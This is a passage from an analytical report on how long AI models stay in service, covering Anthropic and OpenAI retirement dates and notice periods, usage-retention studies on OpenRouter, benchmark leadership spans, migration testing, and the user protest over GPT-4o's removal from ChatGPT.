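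The estimate of 14.0 months is approximate. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with Greenwood's formula, runs from 389 to 504 days, or roughly 13 to 17 months. S falls only just below one half on day 427, so small changes to the data can move the median to the next retirement. Measuring from the date in each snapshot's name instead of from launch gives a median of 485 days, or about 16 months. Treating the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a single model released in June 2024 gives 472 days.

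Even that range assumes that the retirements are independent, which they are not. Anthropic retired the 11 models on only eight dates, sometimes two on the same day.

The method also assumes that a model still in service has the same chance of remaining in service as earlier models had at the same age. This is false for Claude Opus 4.5, because Anthropic has already set its retirement for 22 January 2027, when it will be 424 days old. Counting that retirement as if it had already happened leaves the median at 427 days.

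Anthropic's one-year minimum also affects the shape of the result, because it keeps S at 100% for almost the whole first year. That plateau doesn't show that customers take a year to lose interest in a model, or that a model becomes outdated soon afterwards. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet five days before the first anniversary of its launch, but exactly a year after the date in its name.

Only two models lasted longer than 17 months, and Anthropic released both in March 2024. They provide little basis for predicting that a model released today will last two years.

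### Shorter lives and shorter notice

Anthropic has kept each year's models in service for less time than the previous year's. The median service life is 20.0 months for the three models in the table released in 2023, 16.4 months for the six from 2024, and 12.8 months for the seven from 2025.

Comparisons of this kind can mislead, because a recent model can appear among the retired ones only if it had a short life. The problem is small for Anthropic's 2025 models, since the company has retired five of the seven and scheduled the retirement of a sixth, Claude Opus 4.5. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 has no end date, and it has already lasted longer than the median, so the median will stay at 12.8 months however long Anthropic keeps it.

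The lifespans of the latest Claude models may have stopped shrinking. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 one year after its launch. It waited about a year before giving notice that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so each has a lifespan of about 14 months. If Anthropic does the same with Claude Opus 4.6, it will retire that model in early April 2027.

Anthropic's notice periods have not followed a straight line. They were long only for a time:

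| Date of notice | Models | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2024 | Claude 1 and Claude Instant | 63 |
| 21 January 2025 | Claude 2, 2.1 and 3 Sonnet | 181 |
| 30 June 2025 | Claude Opus 3 | 189 |
| 13 August 2025 | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 |
| 28 October 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 |
| 19 December 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude 3 Haiku | 60 |
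| 14 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 62 |
| 5 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 |
| 30 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 |
| 23 November 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 |

Since December 2025, Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days' notice of every model retirement. Its 60-day minimum has in practice become its standard notice.

The lifespans of OpenAI's models have also shortened, though they were longer to begin with. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lasted 40 months, and the first GPT-4o lasted 29. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it retires on 11 December 2026, and GPT-5.1 will last about 17.

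This decline may not continue. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and had not set a shutdown date by the start of December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). GPT-5.2 will last at least 18 months if OpenAI gives the six months' notice it promises, but it could be shut down after 15 if OpenAI gives three.

Faster releases are one likely reason for the shorter lives. When OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, it said it would generally "continue to retire models that are two generations back", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. Under such a rule, a model lasts until the company has produced two newer generations, so faster development shortens its life. OpenAI stated the rule only for ChatGPT, and its API customers still have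 access to models several generations old.

### When a listed date is not the real one

Several dates on OpenAI's list turned out to be too early, incomplete or contradictory, so service lives calculated from them may be inaccurate.

OpenAI kept the original GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, available for 21 months past the earliest retirement date it first listed. In June 2023 it announced that it would retire the model in June 2024 "at the earliest". In September 2025 it gave six months' notice for a group of older models with declining usage, including gpt-4-0314, and it shut the model down on 26 March 2026.

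OpenAI kept its commitment, since "at the earliest" allows any later date. But a customer who took June 2024 as the likely end would have switched models almost two years too soon. For the same reason, Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates and Google's earliest possible dates are of little use for predicting when a model will be retired.

OpenAI gave two different shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview. It scheduled the model for shutdown on 26 March 2026, along with gpt-4-0314. In an April email to customers, it listed the model among those due to shut down on 23 October. A developer replied in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model had already disappeared from the API.

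The October date most likely applied to versions that customers had fine-tuned. In July a participant in the thread posted an updated list with March as the end date for the original model and October as the end date for its fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's own list does not make that distinction, and in August 2026 it still contained both dates. Using the later date would overestimate the original model's service life by seven months.

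The record is also unclear for code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's Codex models for programming. A notice on OpenAI's list dated 20 March 2023 gives it and three other Codex models a shutdown date of 23 March, three days later, which is the shortest warning on the list. But a notice dated 6 July 2023 gives code-davinci-002 a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

OpenAI does not explain the second entry. It lists a price for the other general-purpose models in the same table but leaves the price of code-davinci-002 blank. This would fit a model closed to ordinary customers but still running for a smaller group, such as researchers, though the list does not confirm this. If so, most customers did lose access after three days' notice, while the model ran for another nine months.

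In August 2026 OpenAI listed the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as shut down on 23 July. By November OpenAI listed it as available again, with a new notice dated 1 October and a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. It is unclear whether OpenAI postponed the shutdown, restored the model or made a mistake in one of the lists.

Customers sometimes discover such differences by testing. One developer in the forum thread had recorded 16 January 2026 as the shutdown date for codex-mini-latest, a small programming model, but found it still working on 20 January. OpenAI's list now gives the date as 12 February. Emails can also contain mistakes. The April email wrongly included text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into numbers for search, and a correction had to be added to the first post in the thread.

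Even the section a model is listed under can be out of date. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* still listed gpt-4-0314 under "upcoming" deprecations more than two months after the model was shut down.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite old entries on their deprecation pages. Anthropic now recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for Claude 1, although it retired Claude 1 almost a year before Haiku 4.5 existed. OpenAI recommends GPT-4o to users of the Codex models it listed for shutdown in March 2023, more than a year before GPT-4o came out. These changes help customers whose software still uses an old model name, but they make the current pages an unreliable record of what the companies told customers at the time.

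The recommended replacement can also change while a notice period is still running. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 was GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol in November and GPT-6.2 Sol by the beginning of December. A customer who tested the recommended model in August would have tested a different one from a customer who waited until December.

### Three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

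On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the two remaining dated GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. Its six-month minimum notice period would have kept the models running until 14 April.

OpenAI had already published that minimum by June 2026, four months before the announcement, and had followed it in other cases. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3 in June, for a group of audio models in July, and for GPT-5.1 on 1 October, less than two weeks before the GPT-4o notice.

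OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. Neither exception in its policy clearly applies. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models rather than specialised variants. OpenAI has not mentioned any safety or compliance concern about them, and an urgent danger would be hard to reconcile with leaving them available for another three months.

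The notice is about three months shorter than the published terms require. OpenAI could have an undisclosed reason, or could have classified the models in a way that customers would not expect. It gave similar notice, 97 days, for its speech models tts-1 and tts-1-hd, which may or may not count as specialised variants.

Thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum show that some customers objected. One thread, from 30 October, has the words "without required notice" in its title. In another, a developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until it had a replacement that behaved the same way. By mid-November, the first thread had no replies and the second had eight. These numbers are far too small to show how many customers had trouble moving to another model.

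The lost months matter most to customers with fine-tuned models, which stop working on the same day. According to Digital Matters, these customers have no OpenAI base model left on which to repeat the training. The official replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token than any of the four models, but by default it reasons before it answers. That can make it slower, increase the number of tokens customers pay for, and break older software that calls other programs through the model. The last weeks for testing also fall over Christmas and New Year.

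OpenAI could still postpone the shutdown, as it appears to have done with other models. It had not changed the date by 4 December, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still gave it as 14 January.

### One model, several end dates

GPT-4.1 has four end dates, depending on where people use it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with GPT-4o. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, withdrew it from its programming assistant Copilot on 1 June, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026).

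| Model | Service | End date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ChatGPT | 13 Feb 2026 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | GitHub Copilot | 1 Jun 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | Microsoft Foundry | 14 Oct 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI API | 14 Jan 2027 (due) | 21 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Microsoft Foundry, Standard | 31 Mar 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | OpenAI API | 14 Jan 2027 (due) | 29 |
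| Claude 3 Sonnet | Anthropic API | 21 Jul 2025 | 17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Amazon Bedrock, last regions | 27 Nov 2026 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic API | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Amazon Bedrock | 8 Jan 2027 (due) | 17 |

Notice periods differ as much as the retirement dates. On 7 May, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave Copilot users 25 days' notice of the model's withdrawal and suggested GPT-5.5 as the alternative. OpenAI gave its API customers 92 days' notice for the same model and suggested GPT-6 Luna as the replacement.

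Claude models have stayed on Amazon Bedrock after Anthropic retired them from its own API. Claude 3 Sonnet remained on Bedrock after that retirement for almost as long as it had been available on Anthropic's API. A company that needs a particular Claude model for as long as possible may therefore be better off using Amazon, if it already has access there and accepts that the price may rise near the end of the model's availability.

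It is harder to predict which host will keep an OpenAI model longer. When OpenAI kept its models for two years or more, Microsoft's 18-month period usually ran out first. Now that OpenAI retires its models sooner, it can retire one before Microsoft does.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after release. If Microsoft applies its usual 18 months, Foundry customers will be able to use the model until about February 2027. The difference has already confused at least one customer, who asked on OpenAI's forum in November whether gpt-5-mini had a different deprecation date on Azure.

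## What usage data and tests show about staying with a model

Many customers stop using a model long before its developer retires it, but usually only the companies that handle their requests can see when they stop. The best public evidence comes from platforms that offer models from many developers and have released some of their records.

### How OpenRouter's users are tracked

OpenRouter, one of these platforms, lets customers use more than 300 models through a single account and switch between them by changing a name in their software. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed OpenRouter records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The records include the time, model and length of each request, but not its text.

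To measure how long people stay, they grouped users into cohorts by the month in which each person first used a particular model. They then followed each cohort to see how many used the model again in later months:

retention in month m = users in the cohort who used the model in month m ÷ all users in the cohort

If 1,000 people first use a model in June and 400 of them use it in November, retention in month 5 is 40%, whether or not those 400 also used it in between. Retention can therefore rise from one month to the next when people who left come back.

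### Most users leave within months

Most people who tried a model soon stopped using it. Only a few cohorts kept a large share of their users, and those cohorts had usually started when the model was new.

| Model | Cohort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 35–40% active in month 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About 40% active in month 4 or 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | Much higher retention than in any later cohort |
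| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | All | Low retention in every cohort |
| DeepSeek-R1 | April 2025 | Fell, then rose around month 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2025 | Fell, then rose around month 2 |

The figures for the two best recent cohorts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are uncertain because the lead author published different versions. The paper gives about 40% in month 5 for both. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), an essay published the same month, gives almost 35% in month 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and roughly 40% in month 4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

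On either version, fewer than half of the people in these unusually loyal cohorts were still using the model about five months after they started. Anthropic served Claude Sonnet 4 for almost 13 months, and Google served Gemini 2.5 Pro for more than 17, so most OpenRouter users stopped using these models well before the providers stopped serving them.

What the 40% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 shows depends on whether it is for month 4 or month 5. If May counts as month 0, month 4 is September 2025 and month 5 is October. Anthropic released the successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September. A figure of 40% in October would mean that many users stayed with the old model after a better one from the same company became available. The same figure for September would be almost no evidence of that, because the new model was available for only the last two days of the month.

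The data for Gemini 2.5 Pro have a similar problem. Month 5 for its June cohort is November 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November. The retention figures therefore mostly show whether people stayed with a company's current model while competitors released new ones. They provide little evidence of how long people stay once a direct successor exists.

### Losing users is different from losing traffic

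Retention counts every user equally, so a person who tries a model once counts as much as a company that sends it a million requests a day. A model can therefore lose most of its users and keep nearly all of its traffic if most of those who leave were only trying it.

For example, suppose 90 users send a model 10 requests each and another 10 users send it 10,000 requests each. If 60 of the light users leave, the model keeps 40% of its users but 99.4% of its requests.

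Traffic on another platform has roughly this pattern. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) studied 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent between April 2025 and April 2026. They call the platform CompanyX, but two of them work at Chutes, a company that hosts models, and the published dataset carries the company's name. Most users sent few requests and used only a few models, while a small number of heavy users used a much wider range.

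Over 30 days, one heavy user kept to a small, stable set of models, while another also relied on a few models but briefly tried many more within a short period. In a cohort study, the second user would count as a lost customer for nearly every model they tried, even though they had never moved regular work to those models.

Nixon and colleagues released the records with anonymous user IDs, so other researchers could use them to calculate retention by user or by request. The paper groups users by the month they joined, but only to study the length of their requests. OpenRouter's published figures don't include the size of each cohort, so readers cannot tell how many people a retention rate is based on.

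### Why early users might stay longer

Aubakirova and colleagues explain the loyal cohorts with a theory they call the "Glass Slipper" effect, in which some customers have a valuable task that no existing model can do well enough. These customers try each new model until one works, then build their software around it and have little reason to switch. People who arrive later are more likely to be experimenting, because those with the hardest tasks have already found a model.

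The theory is plausible, but simpler explanations also fit the retention data. People who adopt a model in its first days may be more committed to using AI in general. Those who start in September also have more alternatives than those who started in June, so they might leave sooner even if they had the same tasks.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's first users may have already used it in preview. Google had offered preview versions since March 2025 and released the finished model on 17 June. If OpenRouter counted the finished model separately, the June cohort would include people who had used the previews for up to three months and had already decided to stay. Such a cohort would have high retention even without a Glass Slipper effect.

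The data end in November 2025, so the researchers could follow users who started in September for only two months and those who started in October for only one.

Some users in the DeepSeek cohorts appear to have left and later returned. Aubakirova and colleagues think they tried other models and found that DeepSeek suited them better. A temporary price change or an occasional task could produce the same pattern, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right without the text of the requests.

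### Who is missing from the data

OpenRouter's records leave out customers who use a developer's API directly, people who use ChatGPT or another developer's chat app, and organisations that run models on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that they can see little of how businesses use models. The missing customers include many with the strongest reasons to stay with a model, such as a bank that needs months to approve a new one.

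People who choose OpenRouter probably switch more readily than most, since easy switching is one of its main advantages. OpenRouter's records may also exaggerate how many people stop using a model. A company that tests a model on OpenRouter and then buys it directly from the developer looks like a lost user, even if it uses the model more than before.

The number of accounts is also an imperfect measure of the number of customers. A company whose app serves thousands of people may have one account, and Nixon and colleagues suspect that some customers on their platform use several accounts to avoid usage limits.

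Employees of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wrote the OpenRouter study, and both companies have a commercial interest in its subject. OpenRouter says it released the study in partnership with a16z, and the paper lists no independent funder. Aubakirova's essay presents retention as a sign that investors and founders should look for when they judge an AI company. The figures may still be correct, but outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records.

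### What later records add

More recent work on OpenRouter's data suggests that most applications depend on one model at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses records from January 2024 to April 2026, reports that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in the latest month. The median application sent all of its tokens to a single model, so all of its usage has to move when the provider retires that model.

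One month of data cannot show whether these applications had used the same model for a year or switched the week before. The paper also examines how long accounts keep buying AI services, but an account can stay active for years while changing models every few weeks.

The way people use models has also changed since Aubakirova and colleagues collected their data. In October 2025, agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other software, accounted for 10.3% of OpenRouter's tokens. By the summer of 2026, they accounted for most of its tokens, according to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026).

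It is unclear whether agents make customers more or less likely to stay with a model. An agent needs its model to call other software in exactly the right format, so switching models is risky. But a company that can automatically check whether its agent completed a task can test a new model more quickly.

Market shares also show how fast use moves between models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open-weight models, puts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 at 75.6% of inference tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026. These must be shares of open-weight tokens only, because closed models handled about 70% of all OpenRouter tokens over the preceding year.

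A model's share can fall even if nobody stops using it. The two DeepSeek models would have kept all their traffic if total open-weight traffic grew 2.4-fold between those months. That is possible, since the platform's overall traffic grew tenfold in a year, according to Aubakirova.

Meta's models declined more clearly. Their share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run them. Growth in total usage cannot explain a fall to zero, even if the figure is rounded.

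### Old versions remain in use

Records from AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares and connects to many model hosts, show that some customers stay with an older model after its developer releases a new version. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of the service's requests to open-weight models from the last three months of 2025.

DeepSeek-V3/R1, a category that combines two models, received the most requests of any entry in the sample, with 32% of the total for the models shown, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 in August. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, still had users more than five months after the company released Qwen3-32B.

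Several hosts offered QwQ-32B, but it received few requests, so a list of available models would have made it look more popular than it was. Download counts for open-weight models have a similar limitation, because they don't show whether anyone ran the model after downloading it.

Li and colleagues suggest that some customers may keep an older version because they have already checked that it works in their software and adjusted their prompts to it. Testing this explanation would require following customers before and after a new release to see how many switched and when. Their sample comes from one service, so it does not show how common old versions are elsewhere.

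An expensive model can keep some users for years. In the data that Aubakirova and colleagues used, GPT-4 cost OpenRouter customers about $34 per million tokens, roughly 17 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled more than 2,000 times as many tokens, but some customers still used GPT-4.

Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as customers saving GPT-4 for their most demanding tasks. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because by then cheaper models scored higher than GPT-4 on most tests. Some of the requests may have come from old software that nobody had updated.

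### The best model changes every seven weeks

Customers who stay with a model for a year will see many better ones released. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how long each leading model held the highest score.

GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each. None led for as long as 100 days.

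The average lead was also about seven weeks. Sixteen of the 17 models had lost the lead by 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro took it. Those 16 leads lasted 784 days in total, an average of 49 days each.

Developers served these models for far longer than the models led the index. The table compares the two periods for the six models with the longest leads, except o3-pro, which led for 58 days.

| Model | Days in the lead | Service life in days | Share of service life in the lead |
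|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 352 | 1,108 | 32% |
| o1 | 98 | 675 | 15% |
| o1-mini | 96 | 410 | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 84 | 495 | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 491 (due) | 12% |

These models had unusually long leads. A model that led for seven weeks, the median, and stayed in service for 427 days, the estimated median for Claude models, would lead for about 11% of its life. Most models never lead the index, but customers use them because they are cheaper, faster or good enough for the task.

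The Decoder's news article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". However, it often passed between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini lost the lead to o1, o3-pro lost it to GPT-5, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro. An OpenAI customer could have followed all three changes without switching suppliers.

Some of the changes were also too small to matter in practice. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with a score of 150.48 against 150.00, but GPT-5 Pro's uncertainty range runs from about 147 to 157. Epoch AI treats any model with a higher score as the new leader, and says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

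The exact dates are also slightly uncertain. Epoch AI ends GPT-4's lead on 29 February 2024, the date in the name of the Claude 3 Opus snapshot, but Anthropic launched the model on 4 March, which would give GPT-4 another four days. These details don't change the main result, because even a lead twice the median would be short compared with a typical service life.

### What it costs to keep up

One reason to stay with an older model is that new models don't lead for long. At a rate of one new leader every 49 days, the best model would change eight times during the 427 days for which Anthropic typically serves a Claude model. A customer who always wanted the best model would have to test and adopt a new one each time, rather than once after a retirement notice.

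A customer who waits misses out on better answers or lower prices, and then has to switch by a deadline, sometimes with only 60 days' notice. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mainly on how much testing each change requires. A person who uses a model to draft emails can try a new one in minutes, while a hospital may have to repeat a formal evaluation.

A higher average score does not guarantee that a customer's software will keep working. Suppose a company tests both models on 1,000 requests. The old model handles 900 correctly and the new one 930, so the new model looks better. But it might have fixed 70 of the old model's mistakes and made 40 new ones:

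- change in accuracy: (70 − 40) ÷ 1,000 = 3 percentage points better
- previously correct requests that now fail: 40 ÷ 900 = 4.4%

The company's users may notice the 40 new failures more than the 70 improvements, because they relied on the old model's correct answers to those 40 requests. To find such failures, the company has to compare the two models request by request, not just by their average scores.

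Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a company tests 200 typical requests and finds no new failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent tests is 5%:

(1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 10,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 1.5% means 150 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct answer, which is difficult for tasks such as writing or customer support.

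### Few public tests of replacement

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

Formatting caused much of the second decline. The June version put extra marks around its code, which a person could easily ignore but which stopped the code from running when copied directly. A replacement can therefore break a customer's software without being worse at the underlying task.

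Those results show why testing matters, but they do not provide a failure rate for customers moving between models in 2026. Few public tests appear to run real applications on both a recent model and its official successor. Companies run such tests privately and have little reason to publish the results, particularly if their prompts or customer data are confidential.

The large usage studies can show that a user changed models, but not whether the new model gave a worse answer or how much work the change took. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of requests, and the records that Nixon and colleagues released do not contain it.

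Some failures are predictable without a study, such as those caused by settings that newer Gemini models no longer accept. Differences in judgement, tone or handling of unusual cases are harder to predict, and there is no good public estimate of how often they cause problems.

A customer who has to change hosts may need to run tests even when keeping the same model. Li and colleagues found that hosts offering the same open-weight model differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. In their sample, 23 of 29 hosts offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, so a customer who lost access at one would have had many alternatives. But software written for one host could fail at another, even if both claimed to support the same interface.

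### Research that depends on a retired model

Researchers have a stronger reason than most customers to stay with one model. To repeat an experiment, they need the model that produced the original results, even if a newer one is better, whereas a business can accept a replacement that does the job equally well.

After a company retires a closed model, other researchers can still check the original calculations if the authors saved the model's answers. But they cannot ask the model new questions, repeat the test with different wording or find out whether an odd result was a coincidence. Running the experiment on a newer model can show whether the finding applies to that model too, but a different result would not prove the original was wrong.

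By 5 December 2026, four of the six models that had led Epoch AI's index the longest were no longer available on their developers' own APIs: GPT-4, o1, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI was due to shut down GPT-5 six days later. Existing scores for the four withdrawn models remain available, but researchers can no longer run new benchmarks on them through the developers' ordinary services. This makes it harder to measure progress over time on tests created after the models were withdrawn.

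There appears to be no reliable count of published studies that nobody can repeat because a model was retired. OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in 2023 made the risk clear. Counting the affected studies would require knowing which model version each one used, and a paper that lists its model only as "GPT-4" could have used the March 2023 snapshot, which retired in March 2026, or the June 2023 snapshot, which lasted until October. Some retired models also remain available on other hosts or to selected researchers.

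Researchers can guard against automatic routing by recording the snapshot name and date of each test, and by checking the provider's notices before repeating a test.

Open-weight models are safer for this purpose because a researcher can keep a copy of the exact files. Using a host weakens that advantage. Li and colleagues do not assume that every host runs identical weights under the same model name, and hosts can compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which may change its answers. A study that names an open-weight model but not the host may therefore be hard to repeat exactly.

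## How users reacted when ChatGPT withdrew GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users reacting to the withdrawal of a model they wanted to keep is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored a day later for paying users and retired in February 2026. Thousands of people protested, most visibly on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and several researchers have analysed what they wrote.

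### Two withdrawals in six months

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release on 13 May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), no other model had been the default for as long, apart from the original ChatGPT model.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace them all "so users don't have to pick depending on each task". Only Enterprise and Edu customers kept the old models, and only for 60 days. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Willison (2025) writes that the removal was a big surprise to him and to many of the users whose complaints he read on Reddit.

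The next day Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. According to Willison, Altman also said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models. Free users did not get the model back.

A few days later Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for work, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, promised more predictable retirements in an interview quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

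| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Announced its return for Plus subscribers |
| 27 September 2025 | Confirmed that sensitive conversations could switch to another model |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API |
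| 3 April 2026 | Ended its use in business customers' Custom GPTs |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with instructions for a particular task. Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could run theirs on GPT-4o for seven weeks after everyone else lost the model.

The version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had wanted to keep was available in OpenAI's API, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, for only four days after ChatGPT dropped it. OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of that version, Wu notes, and the newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024. OpenAI will retire the last of the dated snapshots, which are different versions of GPT-4o, from the API in January 2027.

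### OpenAI's reasons and its 0.1% figure

In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as developing creative ideas, and because they preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". It said it was now retiring the model because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more settings for tone, and because most people had switched. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

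The percentage is low partly because of OpenAI's decisions. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and paying users had to select it in place of the default. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. A daily count also leaves out most people who used the model only once or twice a week.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a user base approaching a billion, so 0.1% may still have been close to a million people. OpenAI did not publish the number of people or say which total it used to calculate the percentage. But even if the true share of paying users was 2%, the figure supports OpenAI's claim that most of its customers had moved on.

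### How researchers studied the protest

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers 150 posts from the first 48 hours, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito and OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking each sorted every post into one of six categories, and Naito settled the disagreements.

Naito reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the two coders, but this is the plain proportion of posts on which they agreed, since they disagreed on 27 of the 150. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so it should be lower. With these categories, it would be closer to 0.70, which is still reasonable agreement.

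In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) used X's official search tool to collect English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025 that included the hashtag. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts and marked which of ten themes each one contained. A theme counted only if both marked it.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, a far larger sample over a much longer period. After setting aside posts that made no sense on their own, Wu had GPT-4o mini sort the other 57,419 by topic, by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o and by what they demanded. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, so other researchers have little time left to repeat the analysis with the same model.

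So far, one person has independently coded the reasons in 200 posts to check Wu's results. The coder's agreement (kappa) with the majority of five AI models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the topics and demands.

### Attachment was more common than dependence for work

In all three studies, more posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o than described practical reliance on it. The table shows each as a share of all the posts the researchers coded.

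| Study | Posts | Attachment | Work or other practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 58% | 5% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 27% | 13%, of which productivity 4% |
| Wu | 57,419 | 15% | 5% |

The figures for attachment differ so much mainly because the researchers counted different things. Naito put each post into a single category and included any sign of a personal bond. Lai kept short replies, and almost 60% of the posts matched none of the ten themes. Wu counted attachment only when someone gave it as a reason for keeping the model, and 60% of posts gave no reason. Of the rest, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.

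Lai classified 13% of posts as "instrumental dependency", which overstates how many people relied on GPT-4o for work. Most of those posts appear to come from the theme "personal relevance", which covers feeling confident, valued and understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of all posts, matched the theme for productivity and automation. Some people did depend on the model professionally. One described it as a partner in a creative business and called its loss a huge blow.

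Naito also found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but did not test that explanation. People posting in the two languages may also have differed in age, how they used ChatGPT or which online communities they belonged to.

Many protesters also had demands beyond GPT-4o's return. In 46% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. Users asked for continued access in 42% of these posts, for long-term preservation, such as public weights or permanent snapshots, in 3.5%, and for compensation in about 1%.

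### What the protesters cannot tell us about other users

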